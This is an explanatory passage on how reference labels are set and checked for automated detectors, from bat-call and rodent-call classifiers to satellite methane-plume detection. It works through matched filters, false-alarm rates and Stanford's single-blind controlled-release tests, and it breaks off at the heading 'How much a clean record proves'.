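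Location and behaviour can also show which species made a call. For *Testing the performances of automated identification of bat echolocation calls* (2017), Rydell, Nyman and colleagues recorded Daubenton's bats at a Swedish site where no other species hunts low over the water. They gave three programs 2,275 recordings of seven species, plus 190 of rain. All three programs recognised all the rain. They also correctly identified 97–99% of the soprano pipistrelle recordings, because that species calls in a frequency band of its own. Accuracy ranged from 4% to 93% for Brandt's bat and from 0% to 98% for Daubenton's bat. None of the programs could tell these two species apart, and a program that gives both the same name scores high on one and low on the other.

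In the published version, Rydell and colleagues added a test in which people identified a random subset of the files. People did better than the programs but still poorly on the difficult species. In *Human vs. machine*, Jennings, Parsons and Pocock (2008) ran a similar comparison, giving 45 recordings of known species to neural networks and to 26 people with one month to 23 years of experience. People named the right species in 56% of recordings and the right genus (the group of closely related species) in 86%. The networks scored 62% and 92%, but the difference was not statistically significant. People in their first year did worse than the rest, but beyond that experience made little difference. An expert's sign-off on a species label is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and much weaker than a sign-off on a genus.

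Solick and colleagues found the same pattern in programs that American surveyors use. Their test had 1,120 recordings of nine species and 380 of noise. The table gives the results of two programs for some of the species, including four from the genus *Myotis*:

| | Kaleidoscope: sensitivity | Kaleidoscope: share of its labels that were right | SonoBat: sensitivity | SonoBat: share of its labels that were right |
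|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big brown bat | 88% | 91% | 90% | 95% |
| Little brown bat (*Myotis*) | 76% | 86% | 54% | 92% |
| Northern long-eared bat (*Myotis*) | 52% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Eastern small-footed bat (*Myotis*) | 16% | 25% | 36% | 52% |
| Indiana bat (*Myotis*) | 19% | 5% | 41% | 27% |
| Any *Myotis* | 97% | 92% | 78% | 99% |

A third program, BCID, detected only 17% of the big brown bats. Solick and colleagues think the likely cause is that it works on zero-crossing data, which they had to create from full recordings. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kaleidoscope also works on zero-crossing data and did about as well as SonoBat. The test conditions were also favourable, since every recording held at least five ordinary search calls from a single bat. Solick and colleagues expect lower accuracy in routine surveys.

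Misses matter because the Indiana bat and the northern long-eared bat are endangered. Under US rules, if the software finds that one of them was probably present on a given night, an expert must review that night's recordings or a team must try to catch the bats. If it finds presence unlikely, nobody has to look further. *Maximum likelihood estimators are ineffective for acoustic detection of rare bat species* warns that this procedure can wrongly report absence when a species leaves only a few recordings, and proposes that experts inspect every file labelled as a protected species. This would help, but SonoBat correctly labelled only 41% of the Indiana bat recordings, and the expert would not see the rest. The paper also suggests starting a review whenever any *Myotis* seems to be present. Judging by the table, that would miss far fewer recordings.

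Labels can be filtered by accepting only those on which several algorithms agree. The Swiss software BatScope runs three algorithms on each call. *Optimizing passive acoustic sampling of bats in forests* reports that 95.7% of its labels are right when all three must agree, but this rejects 23.6% of calls. The rejected calls are unlikely to be a random sample. In *Comparing automated species identification classifiers for acoustic bat data*, Perks, O'Connell and Goodenough (2026) ran three current classifiers on about 44,000 recordings and found the most disagreement in woodland and wherever one of them reported a *Myotis*. A survey that discards disputed calls will therefore tend to undercount woodland bats and *Myotis*.

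ChiroEcho has a built-in check of this kind because it predicts species and genus separately. The species was right in 92% of test recordings where the two predictions were consistent, but in only 33% where they conflicted. Conflicts occurred in just 2.3% of recordings, so an expert who reviewed all of them would see only about 15% of the species errors. The error rate for the rarest bats is unknown. The classifier got a perfect score on one species, but the test set contained only one 20-second segment of slowed sound for it.

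### Finding and counting rodent calls

Researchers who record laboratory rats know which animals are in the cage, but finding the calls and sorting them into types is difficult. DeepSqueak, one of the most widely used tools, applies an image-recognition network to spectrograms and draws a box around each call.

*TrackUSF, a novel tool for automated ultrasonic vocalization analysis, reveals modified calls* compared DeepSqueak with manual analysis and with TrackUSF, which marks short fragments of sound instead of whole calls. DeepSqueak's default setting for how pure a tone must be gave poor results, so the researchers halved it. Even then, about 10% of its detections merged separate calls, three in one example. If every merged detection contained three calls, 100 detections would represent 120 calls. The error would also grow when rats call in quicker succession, so a drug that changed the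 rhythm of calling could appear to change the number of calls. One weakness of TrackUSF was that how much of each call it marked depended strongly on the chosen threshold.

Checking the boxes by hand reveals false detections but not missed calls. *A Subtype of Ultrasonic Vocalizations during Palatable Food Consumption in Rats* reports checks for both. Trained raters inspected every event DeepSqueak detected in recordings of pairs of rats eating chocolate, slowing the sound where necessary, and removed noises such as footsteps and drinking. They then searched 30 sessions themselves for trills, which are hard to classify with software, and found 443. To count as a trill, a call had to rise and fall regularly in pitch at least three times.

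People need a rule to label calls consistently, but the calls may not fall into natural types. *Classifying sex and strain from mouse ultrasonic vocalizations using deep learning* notes that neither DeepSqueak nor MUPET, a similar program, finds sharply separate types of mouse call. In *chatter*, Youngblood (2025) offers software that treats a sequence of calls as a path through a continuous space instead of sorting the calls into types. The mouse study avoids the need to label types by having its network predict the caller's sex and strain, which researchers can establish without listening to the calls.

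### Clicks from stressed plants

When a plant runs short of water, the column of water in its vessels comes under tension and can snap. Researchers had long picked up the resulting shock waves with sensors attached to the stem. In a 2023 paper in *Cell*, Khait and colleagues showed that the sounds also travel through air. They recorded ultrasonic clicks between 20 and 100 kilohertz from tomato and tobacco plants that were short of water or had been cut. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* recounts that the sounds differed with the kind of stress, which allows a program to infer a plant's condition from its clicks.

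Many things can click, so the claim that the sounds came from stressed plants depends on the controls. *Is There a Role for Sound in Plants?* reports that the plants stood in an acoustically isolated box with echo-absorbing walls. The box blocked noise from the building but not from the pot or the equipment, so Khait's team also recorded pots of soil without plants, and untreated plants. The reference standard for each plant's condition was unusually good because the experimenters had withheld the water or made the cut themselves. A greenhouse is noisier, and a grower there would have to check the program's classifications against something like a soil-moisture probe.

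### Playing the sounds to animals

A label such as "trill" may imply that the animals themselves treat these calls as a kind. People cannot settle whether they do by looking at spectrograms, but they can test it by playing calls from two proposed classes through an ultrasonic loudspeaker and recording whether the animals respond differently. In such playback experiments, rats tend to approach a speaker playing calls of around 50 kilohertz and to freeze or fall quiet at calls of around 22 kilohertz. This supports a division into two broad classes, but not the three-cycle rule for trills, which would need its own test with two-cycle and three-cycle calls of equal loudness.

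If neither class provokes an obvious reaction, researchers can repeat one until the animals stop responding and then switch to the other. A renewed response shows the animals noticed the change. Researchers need several recordings of each class, because otherwise the animals may be reacting to a quirk of one recording. The person scoring the behaviour should not know which sound is playing.

The plant clicks have been through such a test. *Female moths incorporate plant acoustic emissions into their oviposition decision-making process* reports that moths use the clicks of drought-stressed plants when choosing where to lay their eggs. With no plant present, females favoured the side with the recorded clicks, but given two healthy plants, they favoured the one without the clicks. Moths can hear the clicks only from about 1.5 metres, close enough to tell which plant they come from. The paper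 calls the clicks a cue because plants probably did not evolve them to inform insects.

The moths' choices confirm that they hear the clicks and that the clicks affect their behavior. The reversal also shows how hard it is to infer meaning from a reaction, since either experiment alone would have suggested simple attraction or simple aversion. A lack of reaction is even harder to interpret. The animals may be unable to hear the difference, they may hear it but have no reason to act on it in a cage, or the loudspeaker may have distorted the sound.

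Most AI research on animal calls uses a different measure. *Neural Representations, Natural Connections* (2026) compared how well networks pretrained on human speech and on animal sounds recognise individual callers and types of call, and found no consistent advantage for the animal-trained ones. Researchers can independently establish which animal made a call, but call types are categories that people proposed, and a network can reproduce them perfectly even if the animals make no such distinction.

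Software can also help design playback tests by changing one feature of a call sequence at a time. Eversteijn and colleagues edited their bat recordings so that a call began every 50 milliseconds, regardless of the original rhythm. This edit lowered the accuracy of an existing classifier, BatDetect2, only from 58% to 56% on the species it covers. Playing both versions to bats would show whether they notice a rhythm that the classifier hardly uses. Someone would still have to catch the bat to learn which species made the original recording.

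## How hyperspectral images get their labels

Most labels for hyperspectral satellite images come from people looking at a picture that software has computed from the recorded light, because the images are hard to check on the ground. One scene from EMIT, the NASA instrument on the International Space Station, covers about 5,700 square kilometres, and a gas plume may have blown away before anyone can visit the site.

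### From recorded light to a gas map

Take a single EMIT pixel. Sunlight passes down through the air, reflects off the ground and passes up to the instrument, which measures its brightness in 285 narrow bands. Methane along the way absorbs some of the light, weakly at wavelengths of 1,650 to 1,700 nanometres and more strongly from 2,100 to 2,440. If a band's brightness would be *L*₀ without extra methane, the Beer-Lambert law gives its brightness with it:

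*L* = *L*₀ × e^(−α*s*) ≈ *L*₀ − α × *s* × *L*₀

Here α is the amount of extra methane and *s* is how strongly methane absorbs in that band. The simpler version on the right is accurate when the gas absorbs only a small part of the light. α is measured in parts per million times metres (ppm·m) because we can't tell from the light how the gas is spread out. One extra part per million in a layer 500 metres deep absorbs as much as 500 extra parts per million in a layer one metre deep.

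Nobody has an image of the same pixel at the same moment without the gas, so *L*₀ is unknown. The usual solution is the matched filter, which compares the pixel with the rest of the scene. Foote, Dennison and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Accurate Retrieval of Methane Concentration from Imaging Spectrometer Data*, give the formula:

α̂ = (*L* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *t* / (*t*ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *t*)

*L* is now the pixel's whole spectrum, a column of numbers with one entry per band, and *μ* is the average spectrum of the background. The target spectrum *t* is the change in each band that 1 ppm·m of methane would cause in a pixel of average brightness. The covariance matrix *C* describes how much each band varies across the background and which bands vary together, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse. The superscript T turns a column into a row, so the multiplication gives a single number, α̂, which is the estimated extra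 methane.

An example with two imaginary bands shows what the covariance does. Methane absorbs in band A but not in band B. The average brightness is 100 in both, and 1,000 ppm·m of methane darkens band A by 10. The two bands vary equally across the scene, with a correlation of 0.95, because ground that is bright in one is usually bright in the other. The formula then reduces to

α̂ = 100 × [(100 − A) − 0.95 × (100 − B)]

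| Pixel | Band A | Band B | Estimated methane (ppm·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ground, no gas | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Average ground, 1,000 ppm·m of methane | 90 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Slightly darker ground, no gas | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Ground half as bright, no gas | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Ground half as bright, 1,000 ppm·m of methane | 45 | 50 | 750 |
| Mineral that absorbs in band A, no gas | 90 | 100 | 1,000 |

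The filter largely discounts ground that is slightly darker in both bands. Over ground half as bright, the same gas raises the estimate by only 500, because there is less light to absorb. Foote and colleagues correct for this by scaling the target spectrum to each pixel's brightness. The main difficulty is the last row, where the mineral and the gas produce identical numbers. Real filters use many more bands, so a mineral would have to resemble methane in more of them to produce the same numbers, but a partial resemblance is enough to raise the estimate.

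The background figures should describe ground without extra gas. *Multi-Sensor Methane Mapping in a Unified Framework* (2026) calculates them from plume-free pixels, which requires knowing roughly where the plumes are. Foote and colleagues instead estimate the gas, subtract it, recalculate the background figures and repeat.

Software applies the filter to every pixel and colours the pixel according to the result. This produces a false-colour map, in which colours stand for quantities that people cannot see. Another common kind of false-colour map shows three infrared bands as red, green and blue. The choice of colour scale affects what people notice. For example, a few noisy pixels with extreme values can stretch the scale until a weak plume hardly stands out from the ground around it.

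### The analyst and the model use the same map

UNEP's analysts start from a "wide-window" version of this map, which uses a larger part of the infrared to characterise the ground. They can also check a colour photograph, the wind direction, known industrial sites and other images of the same place. UNEP's model receives the wide-window map and three bands of visible light. An artefact on the map can mislead both the analyst and the model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different information.

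Růžička and colleagues found that the F1 score depended much more on the choice of map than on the choice of network. This score combines the share of pixels the network marks as plume that fall inside the analysts' outlines with the share of outlined pixels that it marks. One network scored 44% with a map made by Foote's full method and 63% with the wide-window map. Eight network designs, all using the wide-window map, scored between 61% and 64%.

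In its own test, Foote's method had reduced the error in estimates of simulated plumes by 61% compared with an earlier matched filter. The wide-window map may be better at suppressing the background, but it also has an advantage in this comparison because the analysts drew their outlines mainly on that map. A model that receives the image people labeled has the best chance of reproducing their labels, including any mistakes the image caused.

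A developer can train a network on the recorded light instead of on a matched-filter map. Chen, Lamdouar and colleagues (2025) did this with 86 of EMIT's bands in *Towards Methane Detection On Board Satellites*. But their labels were outlines from NASA's analysts, who look for plumes on a matched-filter map, so the labels still depended on it.

### Surfaces that imitate a gas

Calcium carbonate, the main mineral in limestone, absorbs light near 2,300 nanometres. In *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026), Růžička, Thompson and colleagues think this is why some limestone mines looked like sources of carbon monoxide on their maps. Methane's strongest absorption covers the same wavelengths, and the paper reports that certain minerals also trigger the methane filter. Many of the false plumes on the nitrogen dioxide maps lay over rivers and lakes, possibly because of algae.

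Mixed terrain adds to the problem. *SSRMF* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the matched filter as less effective there because it produces many false methane readings. The average spectrum of a scene with forest, bare rock and a town describes none of them well, so a small patch of unusual ground can stand out even when no gas is present.

Analysts use shape and repetition to identify these errors. A plume usually starts at a source and trails downwind, whereas a quarry has the same outline in every image. A leak that runs for years also reappears in the same place, but its plume changes direction with the wind. These clues are much less useful for a faint plume that covers only a few pixels or appears in a single image.

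### Labels from the ground

The most direct way to label a pixel is to visit the place it shows and record what is on the ground. For gas leaks, the site operator often supplies this evidence. After UNEP reported a plume at an oil field in Libya, the cause turned out to be that the wind had blown out a flare that normally burned off the gas. The operator relit it in June 2025.

Scientists who map soils, crops or minerals can also take a portable spectrometer into the field. They point it at a known surface, measure the reflected light and compare it with light from a white panel. This gives them a reliably labelled spectrum. However, the patch of ground they measure may be less than a metre across, while a satellite pixel 60 metres wide may contain several kinds of ground.

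Laboratories have compiled libraries of spectra from pure substances. UNEP's matched filter takes its methane signature from one of these, a database of gas absorption called HITRAN. A library spectrum helps to identify a pixel only if the substance has a similar spectrum outdoors. A dry mineral powder in a laboratory can reflect light quite differently from the same mineral in wet soil.

### Indian Pines and the trouble with neighbouring pixels

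Indian Pines, a scene of farmland in north-west Indiana, shows how a label can be correct and still mislead. A NASA aircraft recorded it in June 1992, and researchers at Purdue University noted what was growing in the fields. Their map assigns 10,249 of the 21,025 pixels to 16 classes, such as corn, soybeans and woods. The scene became a standard test for programs that classify hyperspectral images.

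Each pixel is about 20 metres across, and the corn and soybeans were so young that they covered less than 5% of the ground. A pixel labelled "corn" was therefore mostly soil and the remains of earlier crops. In the simplest model of such a mixed pixel, its reflectance is the average of its ingredients, weighted by area:

reflectance of pixel = Σ (share of area × reflectance of ingredient)

If soil reflects 30% of the light in some band and corn leaves reflect 50%, a pixel that is 5% corn and 95% soil reflects 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 31%, only one percentage point more than bare soil. A program that labels such pixels correctly may have learned to recognise the soil in particular fields, which would not help it find corn on another farm.

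The usual test would not expose this. Researchers commonly trained the program on a random sample of the labelled pixels and tested it on the rest. Because neighbouring pixels in a field are very similar, nearly every test pixel had a close match in the training data.

The leak is worse for networks that classify each pixel from a small square of pixels around it. In a five-by-five square, a pixel has 24 neighbours. If 10% of the pixels are in the training set, a test pixel in the middle of a field has a 1 − 0.9²⁴, or 92%, chance of having at least one training pixel among its neighbours. The square around that training pixel also contains the test pixel, so the network has already processed the test pixel during training, usually alongside the correct label.

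*Validating Hyperspectral Image Segmentation* (Nalepa, Myller and Kawulok, 2019) compared choosing training and test pixels at random with taking them from separate areas, and found that random sampling gave over-optimistic scores. Separate areas of one scene still share the same weather, season and instrument, so a test on another farm in another year would be more convincing.

Training and test data can also overlap with methane images, because developers cut large scenes into overlapping tiles. For EMIT, Růžička's team assigned whole periods of time to either training or testing, so that no scene contributed to both. The same site can still appear in both, and a site that leaked methane one year may leak again the next. A model given the location might rely on where earlier leaks had been, so the team left location out of the model that UNEP uses, although including it had reduced false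 alarms in tests.

### The United Nations alert system

UNEP's alert system for hyperspectral images covers EMIT and two other satellite instruments, Germany's EnMAP and Italy's PRISMA. Software computes a methane map, and five networks of the same design, each trained from a different random start, estimate where the plumes are. The system averages their estimates and outlines the likely plumes. An analyst accepts or redraws the outlines of plumes that look real and deletes the rest with one click. At least two analysts verify every plume, and a third must confirm it before UNEP notifies a government or company.

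Averaging the networks removes many errors that only one of them makes. A fixed threshold had raised 79,273 false alarms on the 200 full scenes. On the same scenes, a single network caught an average of 213 of the 311 leaks with 3,565 false alarms. The five networks together caught 207 leaks with 1,501 false alarms.

Růžička and colleagues published the results of the system's first 11 months in use:

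| | EMIT | EnMAP | PRISMA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes processed | 15,968 | 7,478 | 1,578 | 25,024 |
| Plumes the model flagged and analysts verified | 1,990 | 659 | 202 | 2,851 |
| Plumes only the analysts found | 707 | 248 | 121 | 1,076 |
| False alarms in scenes the analysts inspected | 12,469 | 14,066 | 2,203 | 28,738 |
| Alerts not yet reviewed | 81,900 | 18,507 | 12,371 | 112,778 |
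| Plumes reported to governments or companies | 642 | 120 | 72 | 834 |

Only about 9% of the reviewed alerts were real plumes, but the alerts still direct analysts to small parts of very large images. The model flagged 73% of the plumes that analysts verified. Its true sensitivity is probably lower, because plumes that both the model and the analysts missed do not appear in the table. The model found 79% of the verified plumes from oil and gas and 81% from waste, but only 63% from coal. Coal mines are often in mountains, where plumes have different shapes, and the training data contained relatively few of them.

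Nearly four-fifths of the alerts were still waiting for review. If 9% of those were also real, the backlog would contain about 10,000 plumes, several times as many as the system had verified. The actual number is probably much smaller, since analysts likely reviewed the most promising images first. UNEP could estimate it by having analysts review a few hundred randomly chosen alerts from the backlog.

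### Checking the EMIT study's false-alarm rate

*Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* describes a model trained without the map or human labels. Its developers, most of them at Google, simulated 3.6 million plumes and added their effect to real EMIT images. The simulation provides the exact outline and amount of gas for every simulated plume. But real plumes may behave differently, and the real images may already contain leaks that the labels omit. The paper argues that the model's success on real plumes shows the simulation is realistic. Testing the model on real plumes relies on the analysts' outlines, which are the largest set available.

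On simulated images, the model found 33% of the weakest plumes and 93% of the strongest. In 1,084 real scenes, it found 84% of the 1,689 plumes that NASA's analysts had outlined. (The abstract of another version of the paper gives 79%.) After filtering, the model made 2,210 detections in those scenes, and about a third matched no outline. Some of these will be false alarms and others will be plumes that the analysts missed.

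The developers had no verified plume-free scenes, so they measured false alarms on 20,000 scenes in which NASA expected very few plumes. They sorted the model's 1,513 detections in those scenes with a spectral fit, a test that re-examines the recorded light.

The test uses 100 to 150 pixels inside the suspected plume. Software pairs each with a pixel outside the plume that looks similar at wavelengths methane does not absorb, then divides the brightness inside by the brightness outside at each wavelength. If the ground is the same in both, its effect cancels out, leaving the share of light that passed through the extra gas. The software then finds the amount of methane that best fits these ratios and calculates two measures of the remaining error. The developers generally accepted a detection if the first was below 0.4 and the second below 0.5. They also accepted some with larger errors if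 the fitted amount of methane exceeded 100 ppm·m.

The 1,158 detections that failed this test may include real plumes, because a weak plume gives a noisy curve that is hard to match. The 355 that passed may include some false alarms, particularly where the software could not find similar ground outside the plume to cancel out the ground's effect.

The paper gives the false-alarm rate as about 0.07 per scene of 120 by 120 kilometres. Neither number fits the rest of the data:

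- Dividing 1,158 by 20,000 gives 0.058 per scene. Counting all 1,513 detections as false would give 0.076.
- A square with sides of 120 kilometres has an area of 14,400 square kilometres. Elsewhere the paper gives the area of a scene as about 5,700, which agrees with the dimensions that Růžička and colleagues report.

The stated figures give about five unconfirmed detections per million square kilometres, while the counts and the smaller area give about ten. Both rates are low for an automatic system. The paper calls its figure a conservative upper limit, but that is true only if nearly all of the 355 are real. The developers had also chosen some of the model's settings partly because they produced few detections in scenes thought to be free of plumes, so the rate may be higher on other images.

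A plane carrying a sharper instrument provided a small independent check, recording five plumes within 30 minutes of an EMIT pass. When the developers blurred its images to EMIT's 60-metre pixels, only three plumes remained visible, and the model found two of those three. The aircraft's data therefore show plumes that people labelling EMIT's map could not be expected to mark.

### Plumes that NASA's analysts left out

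NASA's analysts publish a plume only after three rounds of review. The first reviewer searches the map and outlines possible plumes, the second checks them against earlier images and the surrounding ground, and the third makes the final decision. This process keeps most false plumes out of the catalogue but also excludes some real ones.

In the NASA study, Růžička and colleagues searched about 46,000 scenes from 2024 and 2025 for such omissions. They used UNEP's networks to propose plumes and kept the 646 with the best spectral fits. The first reviewer had already outlined 399 of these, and NASA had published 366. The team examined the other 247 and judged 157 to be real plumes, 37 to have too little evidence and 53 to be unclear. The analysts had thus overlooked 157 of 523 accepted plumes, or 30%. (The paper says "at least 25%".)

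The study suggests several reasons. Analysts are short of time and concentrate on places where they have found leaks before. In Australia, quarries and mines cause so many false readings that analysts may dismiss a real plume as another false reading. Analysts are also more likely to accept a doubtful plume if they can see industrial equipment beneath it. They tend to reject an apparent plume in the wilderness, although a leaking pipeline or a new building missing from their maps can produce one there. A missing label may therefore mean only that the analyst saw no equipment.

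The 157 additions are also human judgements, made by people who knew that the system had flagged each site. But they also had the spectral fit, which uses information that is not in the map, so their verdicts are more credible than verdicts from a second look at the same map would have been.

NASA has used the automatic system every day since January 2026. In three months it processed 7,976 scenes and sent analysts 46 alerts. The analysts judged 43 correct and one incorrect, and left two undecided. The share of correct alerts is far higher than UNEP's because the system reports only plumes with an excellent spectral fit, but this also makes it miss many smaller leaks.

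### Where a plume ends

Analysts who agree that a plume is real may still disagree about its edge, which fades into the background. Where they draw the outline affects the training labels and the estimated size of the leak. Eldering, Guanter and colleagues compared the results of eight teams that analysed the same EMIT measurements of large plumes at four sites. The teams placed the source within about one or two pixels of each other.

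The teams' estimates of the leak rate differed much more. Data Foundation's *Methane Plume Detection and Quantification Intercomparison Analysis Based on EMIT Measurements* (2026) says that they "agreed within 30-50%", but in the underlying report that figure is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their average, so the agreement was looser than it sounds. At 40%, estimates averaging 5,000 kilograms an hour would have a standard deviation of 2,000, and some teams would differ from the average by more than that. Giving every team the same wind speed did not reduce the spread much, which suggests that differences in method, such as where to draw the plume's outline, caused much of it.

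Nobody knew the true leak rates, so all eight teams' estimates could have been too high or too low. A follow-up in August, Data Foundation's *Methane Plume Detection and Quantification on Intercomparison Analysis* (2026), included plumes from controlled releases, where engineers had metered the gas.

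## Blind tests with a truth the tester controls

Engineers can test a methane detector with a controlled release, in which they let out a metered amount of gas while a satellite passes overhead and do not tell the image analysts how much. The reference standard comes from a flow meter, so it does not contain the mistakes analysts make when they read a methane map. But this method works only for the places and leak sizes that the engineers can arrange.

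### How a controlled release works

Stanford University runs the largest of these tests in the desert near Casa Grande, Arizona. *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) describes the autumn 2022 test. Trailers of compressed natural gas fed one of two stacks through a meter accurate to about 0.25%. The staff started each release at least 15 minutes before the satellite was due, so a plume had time to form.

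On some passes they released nothing. Without these blanks, a team that reported methane in every image would get a perfect score.

The teams knew the site's coordinates, the dates of the test and the approximate maximum release, 1.5 tonnes an hour. They did not know whether gas was flowing on a given pass. Stanford withheld the meter readings until every team had submitted all its answers. Researchers call this design single-blind because only the testers know the truth.

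The testers also had to rule out other methane sources that could confuse the results, so aircraft with more sensitive instruments surveyed the surrounding area. The surveys found no detectable source outside the site. Stanford also left one team's size estimates for one satellite out of the main analysis because a colleague of the analysts had seen the site's wind data too early.

### The nine-satellite test

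Stanford timed 82 releases, including blanks, to passes of nine satellite systems. Six teams from companies and universities analysed the images, with these results:

| | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Gas released, team reported methane | 46 |
| Gas released, team missed it | 41 |
| No gas released, team reported none | 34 |
| No gas released, team reported methane | 0 |
| Satellite took no image | 13 |
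| Total | 134 |

Sherwin and colleagues count all 134 as estimates, but in 13 cases the operator had not pointed the satellite at the site, so there was nothing to analyse. The teams were correct in 80 of the remaining 121 cases (66%). They detected methane in 46 of the 87 cases where gas was flowing (53%).

Sentinel-2 and Landsat, which scan the whole globe and are less sensitive to methane, accounted for 25 of the 41 misses. Results also depended on who analyzed the images. The company Orbio Earth classified every valid release correctly from the same Sentinel-2 images in which a team from Nanjing University detected none.

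The teams also estimated how much gas was escaping. Most such estimates start from the total mass of methane in the plume:

leak rate = mass of methane in plume × effective wind speed / length of plume

The effective wind speed allows for the way a plume spreads and is usually lower than the wind speed measured ten metres above the ground. Three teams in a later test calculated it as 0.34 times the ten-metre wind speed plus 0.44 metres per second. Suppose a plume is one kilometre long and holds 100 kilograms of methane. With a ten-metre wind of 3 metres per second, the estimated emission rate is 526 kilograms an hour. If the weather model wrongly puts the wind at 5 metres per second, the estimate for the same image rises to 770 kilograms an hour.

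In the 2022 test, 55% of the estimates fell within 50% of the metered value. The average for each combination of satellite and team ranged from 56% to 456% of the metered value. The teams also underestimated their uncertainty, as their 95% intervals contained the true value only 70% of the time. Stanford then gave them wind measurements from the site and let them revise their estimates. The average error fell, but the new intervals contained the true value only 52% of the time.

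The satellite company Maxar learned the most from the exercise. Its estimates rose almost in proportion to the true amounts but were about 2.3 times too high. After submitting them, Maxar traced the error to an outdated library of absorption spectra. The error probably wouldn't have shown up in a correlation, which ignores scale, or in a comparison of several analysts who used the same library.

### The year-long test of 2025

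Frances Reuland, Adam Brandt and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale throughout 2025 and published the results in *Nature* in October 2026. They timed 481 methane releases to coincide with passes of 11 satellites, and 15 teams in nine countries analysed the images (Heath, 2026, *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test*). The study's supplement, *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*, lists a twelfth satellite system, MethaneSAT, but its team submitted no results. Teams had 30 days after each quarter to submit answers, and the testers then revealed the truth for that quarter.

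idw's *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (2026), a German press release, gives the main results for clear weather. Satellites built to detect methane found 92–100% of the releases. Instruments that teams had adapted from other uses found 62–88%, and the general-purpose land scanners, Landsat and Sentinel-2, found 29–37%. Most estimates of the amount were within 50% of the truth, and the errors in the two directions largely cancelled out. That is good enough for adding up the emissions of a region, but a company accused of one large leak can reasonably ask for something better.

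Clear weather matters even in a desert. The operator of the GHGSat satellites found 47 of the 51 releases it could assess, but clouds ruled out 42 of its 107 scheduled observations.

The low averages for the land scanners hide large differences between teams. The supplement's counts for Sentinel-2 give these rates:

| Team | Uses AI to detect plumes | Releases found | False alarms on blanks | Difference in percentage points |
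|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geolabe | Yes | 8 of 13 (62%) | 1 of 13 (8%) | 54 |
| Momentick | Yes | 37 of 69 (54%) | 12 of 63 (19%) | 35 |
| Orbio Earth | Yes | 38 of 50 (76%) | 23 of 42 (55%) | 21 |
| Kayrros | No | 12 of 69 (17%) | 0 of 62 | 17 |
| ARKA | No | 4 of 14 (29%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 7 |
| UNEP | Yes, then analysts review | 1 of 63 (2%) | 0 of 59 | 2 |
| Nanjing University | No | 0 of 67 | 0 of 63 | 0 |

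The last column is the share of releases found minus the share of blanks that triggered a false alarm. A team that guessed at random would score about zero, however often it reported methane. Orbio Earth found the largest share of releases but also reported methane in more than half of the blanks, so many of its correct detections may have been luck. Nanjing's perfect record on blanks means little because the team never reported a plume in this satellite's data.

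UNEP's poor result is not directly comparable with the 78% sensitivity that Mateo-Garcia and colleagues reported for its Sentinel-2 and Landsat model. The 78% is the share of analyst-marked plumes that the model found, so missing plumes too faint for an analyst to see did not lower it. The Arizona releases counted whether or not anyone could see them, and the equipment could release only about 1,250 kilograms an hour, near the bottom of the range of roughly 1,000 to 5,000 that Sherwin and colleagues give for these satellites' detection limit. UNEP's system is therefore not necessarily bad at finding the large leaks it usually looks for, but the 78% does not apply to leaks in general.

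### False alarms from AI methods

The press release says that AI-based analyses produced 79% false alarms. This is probably AI's share of all false alarms, which is 82% by the supplement's counts. It cannot be a false-alarm rate, because the supplement lists 58 false alarms in 302 blanks (19%) for AI methods and 13 in 317 (4%) for other methods.

The gap between 19% and 4% is too large to be chance, but the use of AI explains only part of it. Orbio Earth produced 34 of the 58 false alarms and Momentick another 23. UNEP's team also used AI and raised no false alarms in about 100 blanks, perhaps because analysts reviewed the alerts or because the system required stronger evidence. The difference between AI and other methods was statistically significant only for Landsat and Sentinel-2. On Sentinel-2, the three AI companies also found more releases than anyone else, and they hold the top three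 places in the table's last column. They seem to have extracted more information from weak images but set the threshold for an alarm too low.

*A new deep learning model maps global methane emissions from space* (Batchu, 2026) announced Google's model for images from EMIT. Google's team probably used a version of it in the test, and found five of seven releases. No usable EMIT image happened to be a blank in the two quarters when Google took part, so the test cannot measure how often the model raises false alarms. With only seven releases, the result is also compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

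Overall accuracy is again a poor guide. UNEP's team classified 33 of 40 images from the German satellite EnMAP correctly, or 82.5%. Gas was flowing in 36 of them, so a team that always said yes would have scored 90%. To check for real skill, the researchers shuffled each team's answers among the images 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled answers did as well. For this case the result can be worked out by hand. UNEP's team had answered no 11 times, and those answers included all four blanks. The chance of that happening at random is

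(11/40) × (10/39) × (9/38) × (8/37) = 0.004

UNEP's team therefore almost certainly did better than guessing, despite scoring below the always-yes strategy.

### Detection-probability curves

A single detection rate depends on the sizes of the releases as well as on the system. Testers can make any detector look good by releasing more gas. The better summary is a detection-probability curve, which gives the chance of detecting a leak for each leak rate *q*. It usually has an S shape, and a common formula for it is

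*P*(*q*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*q* − *m*)/*w*))

Here *m* is the leak rate that the system detects half the time, and *w* describes how gradually detection improves as leaks get larger. If *m* is 150 kilograms an hour and *w* is 30, the system detects 12% of leaks of 90 kilograms an hour and 95% of leaks of 240. Two honest tests of the same system could therefore report these two detection rates just because they used releases of different sizes.

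Testers estimate *m* and *w* by releasing gas at many rates and fitting a curve to the yes-or-no answers. Releases near the middle of the curve are the most useful, because everyone finds the very large ones and misses the very small ones. Testers also need blanks, because only blanks can measure the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of an alarm at a leak rate of zero.

Each curve applies only under particular conditions. According to Heath, satellite instruments reliably detected releases of about 50–200 kilograms an hour under ideal conditions, with few clouds and moderate wind. Stronger wind thins a plume faster. The supplement reports that the adapted instruments became less accurate once the wind exceeded 3 metres per second.

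In the lower part of the curve, the faint plumes that a team reports will also look larger on average than they are, even if its method has no bias for large plumes. Near the detection limit, whether the team sees a leak depends on random noise. The team misses the leak when noise weakens the signal and detects it when noise strengthens the signal, which makes the size estimate too high.

### How much a clean record proves

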